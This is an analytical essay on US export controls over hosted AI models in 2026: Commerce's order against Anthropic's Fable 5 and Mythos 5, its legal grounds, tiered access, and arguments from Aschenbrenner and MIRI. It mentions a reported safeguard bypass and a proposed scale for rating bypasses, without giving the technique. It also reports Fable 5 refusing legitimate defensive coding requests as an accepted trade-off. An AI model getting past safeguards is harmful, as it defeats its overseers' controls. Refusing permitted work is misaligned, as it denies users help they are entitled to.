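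The bypass does even less to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted partners. A fear that foreign intelligence services might gain access to the model through a partner or an employee would explain it better.

The government's own account also makes it harder to defend the order as motivated by security alone. Sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release as the first test case for its new executive order on AI. If officials wanted to show other developers that they must cooperate, they had a reason to act that did not depend on how dangerous Fable 5 was. A developer that ignores warnings is still a security problem, because dangerous flaws go unfixed for longer.

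Relations between the two sides were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that a federal judge in California found in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a companion case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither court ruled on the June order, and the government may have had a sound reason for that order even if it treated Anthropic unfairly over the label.

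### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners again. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

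The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while the public version remained unavailable. This makes sense if the government cares mainly about who uses a model, because it can check a list of 100 organisations but not everyone who opens an account. Commerce also had a security reason for choosing these organisations, since those that run power grids or banks need to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The exemption gave no similar relief to scientists or ordinary businesses.

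Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic announced more specific measures the same day:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also stops more harmless coding requests.
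- It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic might well have agreed to much of this without a shutdown. It had been working with federal agencies on AI security for about two months before the order, and for nearly two years it had let the government test its models before release. Supporters of the order can point out, though, that the government obtained all this in less than three weeks.

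The withdrawal is also conditional. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the government has not disclosed the commitments' precise terms. A company that builds products on these models therefore cannot tell what would make the government cut off access again.

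### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations let the bureau require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

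The military-intelligence provision is an awkward basis for an order that covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support to fears about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency might use an account in Canada, much as Chinese companies have obtained chips through intermediaries. That risk would justify checks on Canadian customers more easily than a licence requirement for all of them.

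The emerging-technology provision has no such limit by country. However, the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify such a technology, and the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had met these requirements.

Both provisions concern exports, so Commerce also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer's use of software over the internet is not an export unless the provider also transfers the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website when the order came out. It adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

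Commerce faces a further difficulty with foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed export rule applies only if the developer releases technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable 5 user receives neither, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights, the design or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

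Commerce's best response may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way, so in a sense enough answers do reveal the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from ordinary finished software to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished software. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary user asks, so the security risk is a reason to limit bulk use by rival developers, but it hardly justifies cutting off a foreign lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

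The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's narrower theory that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains the information someone needs to make a controlled item. For example, if a model gave instructions for building a restricted missile part, those instructions could need a licence even if access to the model did not. This would tie the restriction much more closely to the danger. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

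The November rule on rented computing at least applies to shipments of chips. In June nothing crossed a border except questions and answers.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not make up the ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was unavailable. That is Legion's own estimate of its losses, but it shows how a restriction aimed at foreigners can hurt an American business.

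Legion asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

According to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July, days after the government withdrew the order. No judge therefore decided whether using a hosted model can be an export. Legion's chief executive had said he sued partly because the government could do the same to another company, and the outcome leaves that possibility open.

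### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, the administration issued an executive order that set up a voluntary way for developers and officials to work together before a model's release. According to Spencer Fane, the government may have up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before its release. The order gave national security and cybersecurity officials 60 days, until early August, to develop classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

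The executive order expressly states that it does not require a government licence or permit. Spencer Fane argues that the action against Anthropic made this voluntary scheme coercive in practice, because developers now know that Commerce may respond to a dispute with an order backed by criminal penalties. A developer could still release a model without review, but at much greater risk than the text of the executive order suggests.

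OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards shows how the arrangement worked. The company previewed the model's capabilities to the government, then released it on 26 June to a small group of partners first, as the government had requested. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them government-approved, which would give officials a larger role than OpenAI's wording implies. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider access in the following weeks. Meanwhile, it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Axios reports that the company also said such reviews were not sustainable.

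In mid-July, Spencer Fane still found that no regulator was clearly responsible for these decisions and that there was no transparent process for making them. The classified tests might make the decisions more consistent, but no easier for outsiders to check. Secrecy has a security purpose, since attackers could use a published test of cyber abilities to learn which models to seek out. But if officials keep the criteria secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they hold models back solely because of the danger. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models had them.

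### Tiers that developers set themselves

Before the government intervened, developers had begun to use tiered access, which gives vetted users more of a model's capabilities than the public gets. Anthropic's programme for this is Project Glasswing, whose members use Mythos-class models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners that it trusted to use it for defence. The government then directly helped decide who qualified, through the list of 26 June. After the withdrawal, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to add more American and international partners. As of 30 June, it had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, so a foreign company that defends a power grid still had to wait.

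The public version, Fable 5, lacks the model's strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, uses smaller AI systems to check each exchange, and reviews past use for signs of misuse. These checks block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a tool that breaks into a network, but also many that could serve either attack or defence. A security engineer who asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in her own company's code may therefore get a refusal, and Anthropic passes such requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company accepted these mistaken refusals so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

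| Tier | Who qualifies | Who decides | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Anthropic | Help with many cyber tasks, including some harmless ones |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners that do defensive work | Anthropic, in coordination with the government since June | Less than in Fable 5, since it has fewer safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, first release | A small group of trusted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request; Semafor calls the partners government-approved | The whole model, from everyone else |

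OpenAI also has access tiers, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and limits on the cyber features of its later model GPT-6 Astra.

A tier protects against misuse only while the public version's safeguards hold, and the June dispute showed that developers and governments had no common way to judge how badly a safeguard had failed. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose to score each bypass on four questions:

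- How much does it add to what people can already do with other tools, including weaker models?
- How many kinds of harmful task does it open up?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can others find or learn the technique?

On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two questions, because other models could do the same and it unlocked only one kind of behaviour. A technique that let any user attack many kinds of system on the first try would score high on all but perhaps the last. Officials could use such a scale to match a restriction to the danger. But the companies drafting it sell models or access to them, and a low score can keep their products on the market. A government would therefore need its own testers to check the scores.

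## The view that security reasons are enough

Commerce's order of June 2026 made no allowance for lost sales or interrupted research. Some people think restrictions on frontier AI generally shouldn't make such allowances. Some of them fear that a rival state could gain a decisive military lead, and others fear that certain AI systems are too dangerous for anyone to build.

### A lead that could settle military power

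In a 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan replaced a more limited test for export controls with the goal of "as large of a lead as possible." According to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the United States used to refuse an export if the item had a likely military use, or if the sale would end America's advantage in a commercial technology that might have military uses. Sellers could argue that a chip was too ordinary or too old to matter, but almost any advanced chip matters under Sullivan's standard because each sale narrows the lead. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

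In his speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan argued that computing is a "force multiplier" that speeds up progress in many other fields. He said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces over time. But he also promised to hear from industry, and described America's technological edge as both a domestic and a security matter.

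Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

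He adds that a lead over rivals makes AI safer. A country two years ahead can pause for six months to check that it controls its systems, but one only two months ahead probably won't dare to. If so, selling chips to a rival increases the danger both by arming the rival and by hurrying everyone else.

Aschenbrenner therefore wants the largest computing clusters built in the United States. A late 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment describes the risks of building them in the Gulf states instead. A host government could steal a model's weights or seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. According to the article, some members of Congress shared these worries and backed bipartisan bills to stop American companies from releasing open-weight models. It reports that such advocates consider preserving a lead "a more than sufficient strategic justification".

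Some developers also defend the chip controls on security grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that DeepSeek's progress made the controls "even more existentially important". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his argument that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably put more talent and money into its military uses. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company stands to gain from them.

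This case assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon, that its owner can quickly turn it into weapons, and that the restriction will preserve the lead. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the first, arguing that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress since then has been fast, but turning AI into weapons takes more than capable models. CNAS (2025) reports that both the American and the Chinese governments see AI as potentially decisive for military advantage. If AI mostly improves supply and targeting, though, a lead is valuable but doesn't justify every measure to keep it.

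Aschenbrenner's own figures also weaken the case for chip controls. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimates that the controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks stolen research secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. By these estimates, better security at American laboratories would protect the lead more than chip controls do.

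### Capabilities too dangerous for anyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, thinks superintelligence would be unsafe even under American control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. They argue that developers cannot reliably give an AI system particular goals, and that a system with the wrong goals that was more capable than humanity would plausibly cause human extinction. They say that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that this is unacceptably high.

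An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's version is more detailed. Its main limits, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives them, are these:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
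- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² operations needs approval from the coalition, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move them to monitored facilities.

These limits are far stricter than any American rule. The 2025 control on model weights began at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times what MIRI would allow. A well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about 16 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need about five years to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a hidden cluster of that size could hardly break the training ban.

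Better training methods could change that, so MIRI would also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train general-purpose models with much less computing power. A university group trying only to save electricity could therefore fall under the restrictions.

The agreement lets people keep using current AI and permits narrow applications in medicine, science and industry. Most of these exceptions fit the scope reading, because MIRI thinks such systems pose little danger. The coalition could also authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes. If it accepted some danger for the sake of the medicine, it would be weighing security against medical benefits.

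Aschenbrenner and MIRI both put security first, but they disagree about whether to build superintelligence or ban it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that understood the stakes would be tempted to cheat and race ahead. In MIRI's proposed agreement, Scher and colleagues would have the United States give up its lead under inspection. They agree that stopping alone would achieve little, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They argue that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could detect and deter countries that refuse to sign. The agreement would also permit military strikes as a last resort.

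### Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

The most important argument for both versions is that some harms are permanent, while a company can usually make up lost profits. A government that holds back a safe model for a year deprives people of a year of its benefits, but allowing the release of a model that causes a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars and engineered diseases, but not a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that no one could overthrow because its soldiers and police were obedient robots.

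This is a good reason to wait when officials expect to learn something from waiting. But restrictions can also do permanent damage, as when a patient dies before a delayed treatment arrives. Lost sales can also harm security by strengthening a rival. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes a common criticism of the 2022 chip controls, that they would give Chinese chip designers, who had lacked customers, the revenue they needed to catch up. If the critics are right, even someone who cares only about security has to count lost sales.

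Letting a model's weights spread is the clearest example of a decision that officials cannot reverse. A RAND report on protecting weights found at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Research ideas are even harder to contain. According to another RAND report, they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen and could save an adversary years of work.

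Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that ordinary commercial access to a hosted model can also become a strategic transfer. A rival can keep whatever it has learned from the model's answers, but the provider can still revoke access, so the argument from irreversibility supports stricter rules for weights than for hosted models. The argument matters only if the weights are dangerous, and Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, would not have helped China much.

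Supporters of this view also put the burden of proof on the seller. They argue that officials should not have to show that a model will cause a disaster, because the disaster might have happened by the time they could. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly rejects smaller first steps because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues add that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller and much less likely accidents.

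It is hard to decide how much a seller must prove. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do harm, just as a bookshop can't show that about its chemistry textbooks, so requiring certainty would amount to a ban. A lower standard needs a numerical threshold, which should depend on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous model and how bad it would be to block a safe one.

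### A small model of the decision

Suppose a restriction prevents an expected harm *h* and costs a benefit *b*, measured in the same units. The expected harm is

*h* = *p* × *L* × *s*

where *p* is the chance that someone would otherwise use the item to cause the harm, *L* is the size of the loss, and *s* is the share of the risk that the restriction removes.

Someone who weighs security against other interests restricts the item when *h* is greater than *b*. Someone who counts security alone ignores *b* and restricts the item either whenever *h* is above zero or whenever *h* passes some threshold. The table applies these rules to three invented items, using invented numbers and a threshold of 20.

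| Invented item | *p* | *L* | *s* | *h* | *b* | Weighing | Any harm | Threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model that an army could use for paperwork | 10% | 40 | 50% | 2 | 60 | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
| Large cluster of rented chips | 3% | 2,000 | 50% | 30 | 45 | Allow | Restrict | Restrict |
| Weights of a model that can design a pandemic virus | 1% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 300 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

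Hardly anyone defends the rule against any harm. It restricts all three, and it would also restrict spreadsheets and lorries, which armies use every day.

A threshold looks more reasonable, but someone has to choose it. The government would restrict the chip cluster at a threshold of 20 but not at 35. If officials prefer 35 because 20 would block too much useful business, they are counting *b* after all. A fixed threshold also ignores changes in cost. Suppose a new supplier of harmless computing appears, so that restricting the cluster costs only 25. Weighing would then favour the restriction, because it prevents more harm than it costs, but the threshold rule would give the same answer as before.

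One could defend a threshold without weighing its downsides by arguing that nobody may expose others to a grave risk without their consent, whatever the gain. Scher and colleagues come close to this when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The principle applies much better to a danger to bystanders everywhere than to a chip that might give a foreign army a modest advantage.

The model also shows how heavy the burden of proof should be. Restricting an item is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *b* ÷ (*L* × *s*). For the virus model, this threshold is 300 ÷ 500,000, or 0.06%, so its developer should have to show that the chance of disaster is lower than 0.06%. For the chip cluster, the threshold is 4.5%. A seller should therefore have to prove more when the possible loss is large compared with the benefit, but this conclusion depends on weighing the two.

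### When security is enough in practice

People who hold this view can accept the model and reply that security is still a sufficient reason in practice, because weighing makes no difference in the cases they care about. In the table, the answer would be the same even if the benefit of releasing the virus model were ten times larger. Officials would not need to know the exact loss from the restriction, only that it could not plausibly exceed 5,000.

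MIRI's researchers admit that a halt would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian control, but they conclude that racing towards superintelligence is worse. Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison when he argues that American laboratories would do better to progress at 90% of their current speed with secure secrets than at full speed with stolen ones.

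Whether the risk of extinction justifies halting AI development depends on how large the risk is, how much of it a halt would remove, and how many deaths superintelligence could prevent. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would mean about 120 million deaths that could have been prevented, so it would have to remove more than 15% of the extinction risk to be worthwhile. If superintelligence could prevent half of them, the halt would have to remove more than 75%. If the extinction risk were 1% instead of 10%, even a halt that removed all of it would prevent only 80 million expected deaths, too few to justify it in either case. The case for a halt is much stronger if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

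The probability *p* matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it records only opinions. Without evidence for *p*, someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough loss.

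People can also easily confuse the danger of a technology with the harm that one restriction prevents. Losing a war to a rival with superintelligence would be a disaster (an enormous *L* in the model), but refusing one shipment of chips may hardly change the odds of losing (a tiny *s*).

Protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft probably passes this test. It makes developers' work somewhat slower and less convenient, but ordinary customers can keep using the hosted version. Justifying it requires evidence that the model can do something dangerous that models already available for download cannot, and that a thief could run it.

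Security reasons alone would probably also justify a ban on publishing the weights of a model that greatly helped people make weapons of mass destruction. To measure how much a model helps, testers could give similar groups of volunteers a harmless but comparable task, some with the model and some with only existing tools, and see how much further the first group got. They would also need to check whether safeguards on a hosted version held, since a safe hosted version would preserve most of the model's benefit despite the ban. Security reasons could plausibly justify refusing to sell advanced chips to a known weapons laboratory too, and the main evidence in that case would be the buyer's identity.

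The June order is much harder to defend this way, because Commerce would have needed evidence that the bypass could unlock more than Anthropic's tests showed.

A ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country affects many harmless buyers, so *b* is large. Its supporters would have to show that a short lead could decide a war, that the rival cannot replace the chips in time, and that the lost revenue will not help the rival replace them. The Carnegie article points out that people who expect sudden breakthroughs soon may think any delay to a rival is worth pursuing. Those who expect AI to spread over decades have much less reason to pursue one.

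For MIRI's halt, *h* and *b* could both be larger than for any other restriction. The proposal needs evidence that the risk of extinction is high, that inspectors could find secret training, and that the limits are in the right place. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

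## The view that security must be weighed against commerce and science

MIRI's limits would stop a great deal of harmless work to be sure of stopping the dangerous kind. People who favour weighing security against commerce and science ask how much those two would lose for that extra certainty, and whether a narrower rule would protect people nearly as well.

### A small yard with a high fence

American officials call the narrow approach "a small yard with a high fence". The government selects the few technologies that matter most to security, controls them strictly and leaves the rest to ordinary trade. Sullivan applied the phrase to the chip controls in 2023, within a year of calling for as large a lead as possible. The phrase sets no limit on the size of the yard, so officials can keep using it while they restrict more technologies.

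The case for a small yard is that a few buyers usually account for most of the danger, while a broad rule burdens everyone. In the previous section's invented example of a rented chip cluster, requiring licences for all customers prevented an expected harm of 30 and cost 45. Suppose a rule limited to customers with military ties, or with owners they won't disclose, would prevent 27 and cost 9. The narrow rule would have a net benefit of 18, compared with a net loss of 15 for the broad one. Extending the rule to all customers would prevent only 3 more units of harm and add 36 units of cost. But this depends on officials being able to identify the dangerous customers. If most military users could hide behind front companies, the narrow rule might prevent only 5, and then neither rule would be worth its cost.

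*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right Washington think tank, argues for narrowly written controls on AI that balance military and economic interests. It criticises a bill that would have covered any AI system that someone "could foreseeably" modify into a serious security risk. That wording could include the face recognition that airports and banks use, because armies use it too. The think tank would rather restrict the underlying models, or specific uses such as autonomous drones, than the products that companies build on those models.

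Gallagher and colleagues also hold that security benefits should outweigh economic, technological and political costs. In 2023 they thought that the most powerful stakeholders would consider withholding AI neither feasible nor desirable, and that attempts to deny access to it would probably fail because it is almost entirely software. This is a stronger argument against controls on models than against controls on chips, which only a few factories can make.

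### What the export control statute requires

Congress wrote much of this view into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) allows controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential and so harm American security, or to significantly further American foreign policy. The word "significant" excludes many items, probably including a translation model that an army uses for paperwork.

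Congress also told officials to focus on "core technologies" that could be used to pose a serious threat, and to limit unilateral controls to protecting specific American interests. *Out of Control*, a law journal article, concludes that the Act does not give Commerce unlimited authority and requires it to target unilateral controls narrowly.

The last paragraph of the policy statement lets officials use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, that would rule out nearly every control. A chip control, for example, does nothing to help NATO forces work together, which is one of the objectives. Congress more likely meant that officials should consider all the objectives when they run the system. Even on this looser reading, an official who refused to consider economic effects would be ignoring part of the statute.

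A separate section, 50 USC 4817, deals with emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to FindLaw's copy, officials who identify such a technology must allow a period for public comment and take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how effective controls would be at limiting its spread abroad.

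Cremean applies these factors to AI and finds that hardware controls might bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall, and that software controls would have limited effect. She still wants regulators to keep AI under review, because the balance could change. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on fourteen broad categories of emerging technology, including AI. The public objected to controls on whole categories, and BIS issued few direct controls on AI software for years afterwards.

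The three factors constrain officials less than they seem to. Officials must "take into account" each one, but Congress set no threshold at which any of them rules out a control. The factors also apply only to technologies that officials identify under this section, and Commerce has a general power under another section to list controlled items. Once officials identify a technology, Commerce must normally require a licence to export it to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

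Congress did write some commercial exceptions into the section. The Commerce Department need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when it contributes to work on technical standards. Officials may also reconsider whether the United States should maintain a control alone if a group of allied governments declines for three years to adopt it after the United States proposes it.

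### How far courts can check compliance

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually ask a judge to strike down a federal regulation as arbitrary, for instance because the agency overlooked an obvious cost. But Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export controls from the Act's requirements on public comment, hearings and judicial review (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024).

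The duty to weigh and the exemption from review both date back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, in which the U.S. Congress used the same "only to the extent necessary" wording. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable". Congress seems to have meant the duty to weigh mainly as an instruction to officials, which Congress itself would enforce. The President must still notify two congressional committees before the export regulations change and explain the reasons for the change.

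Companies can still ask for *ultra vires* review, in which a judge decides only whether an agency has exceeded its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020, Commerce accused it of using forced labour, which the company denies, and put it on the Entity List. Foreign parties on the list generally may not receive American exports. The company argued that Congress had authorised the list only for threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programmes.

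Changji Esquel argued, in effect, that Commerce could list a company only on security grounds, and it lost. The judges said Congress had listed protecting human rights among the Act's purposes and had let Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. They said a challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and that judges owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and security. They compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

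A company could therefore hardly win by arguing that BIS had weighed the costs badly. Congress ordered "full consideration" of the economic impact but prescribed no result, so a judge would probably intervene only if BIS had openly refused to consider that impact. The emerging-technology section flatly forbids controls on certain informational materials, so Legion's argument on that point in its abandoned suit over the June 2026 order may have been more promising than a complaint about costs.

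Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, writes that courts have become less willing to defer to the government in areas related to national security. Exporters may benefit less than others, because much of the change she describes involves the statute from which Congress exempted export controls. The Supreme Court also confirmed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that *ultra vires* review is narrow.

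Judges can look more closely when a case falls outside the export statute. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the California judge in the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain label found no credible threat behind it. Companies can also use freedom-of-information law to find out why officials acted. WorldECR (2025) reports that a judge found BIS had not adequately justified withholding its records on the listing of YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker. But a company that obtains such records still has to find a court that will act on them.

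### The security exception in trade law

In international trade law, the main issue is whether a government's security reason is genuine. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban exports or discriminate between trading partners. But Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) lists these as situations involving nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

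A WTO panel considered the exception after Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the words "it considers" made the exception self-judging, so nobody else could decide whether a government had used it properly. The United States has long held a similar view. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note on the case, describes the panel's 2019 report as the first WTO ruling to discuss the exception.

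The panel held that the clause on emergencies is "not totally 'self-judging'", as Mayer Brown (2019) reports. It decided for itself that relations between Russia and Ukraine amounted to an emergency. Russia could define its own security interests and judge what was necessary to protect them, but only in good faith. It had to describe those interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and its restrictions had to be a plausible way of protecting them. The panel expected a fuller explanation the further a situation was from war.

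Russia passed these tests and won. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a later study of the case, found obvious economic motives behind the restrictions and questioned Russia's good faith. A government with mixed motives can apparently still rely on the exception if its security explanation is plausible enough.

The United States did worse in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled against its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The Trump administration had argued in 2018 that imports threatened industries the armed forces depended on, but the panels did not accept that the worldwide glut of metal amounted to an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because successive American administrations have blocked the appointment of its members. The rulings are therefore not binding.

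China brought its complaint over the chip controls, DS615, a few days after those rulings. Kanth (2022) reports in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China accused the United States of over-stretching the concept of national security. The January 2026 index entry for *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), still listed the case as pending, and no panel has ruled on it. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, USTR replied that it was reserving the American position on national security issues in WTO disputes.

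If a panel did rule, a ban on selling chips to Chinese weapons laboratories would quite easily fit the clause on supplying a military establishment. A ban that also covered online shops would probably depend on the emergency clause, and the panel would have to decide whether the rivalry between the two countries was grave enough to count as an emergency. This gives governments a reason to draw controls narrowly. But once the exception applies, the panel does not weigh the lost trade against the gain in security, so trade law only partly supports the view that security must be weighed against commerce.

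### Protection for science

During the Cold War, American scientists won a clearer limit on controls than business ever did. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities or scientific publications. The panel argued that the United States would be safer if its science advanced quickly in the open than if officials tried to keep it secret.

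The Corson report recommended restricting unclassified university research only where four conditions all held:

- The field was moving fast, and little time passed between basic science and its application.
- The work had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source guarded the information equally well.

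In 1983, a U.S. Senate committee voted to amend the export control law to include a statement supporting scientific communication, and Congress enacted one in 1985. The policy statement in the 2018 Act contains no equivalent, although it calls for American leadership in science.

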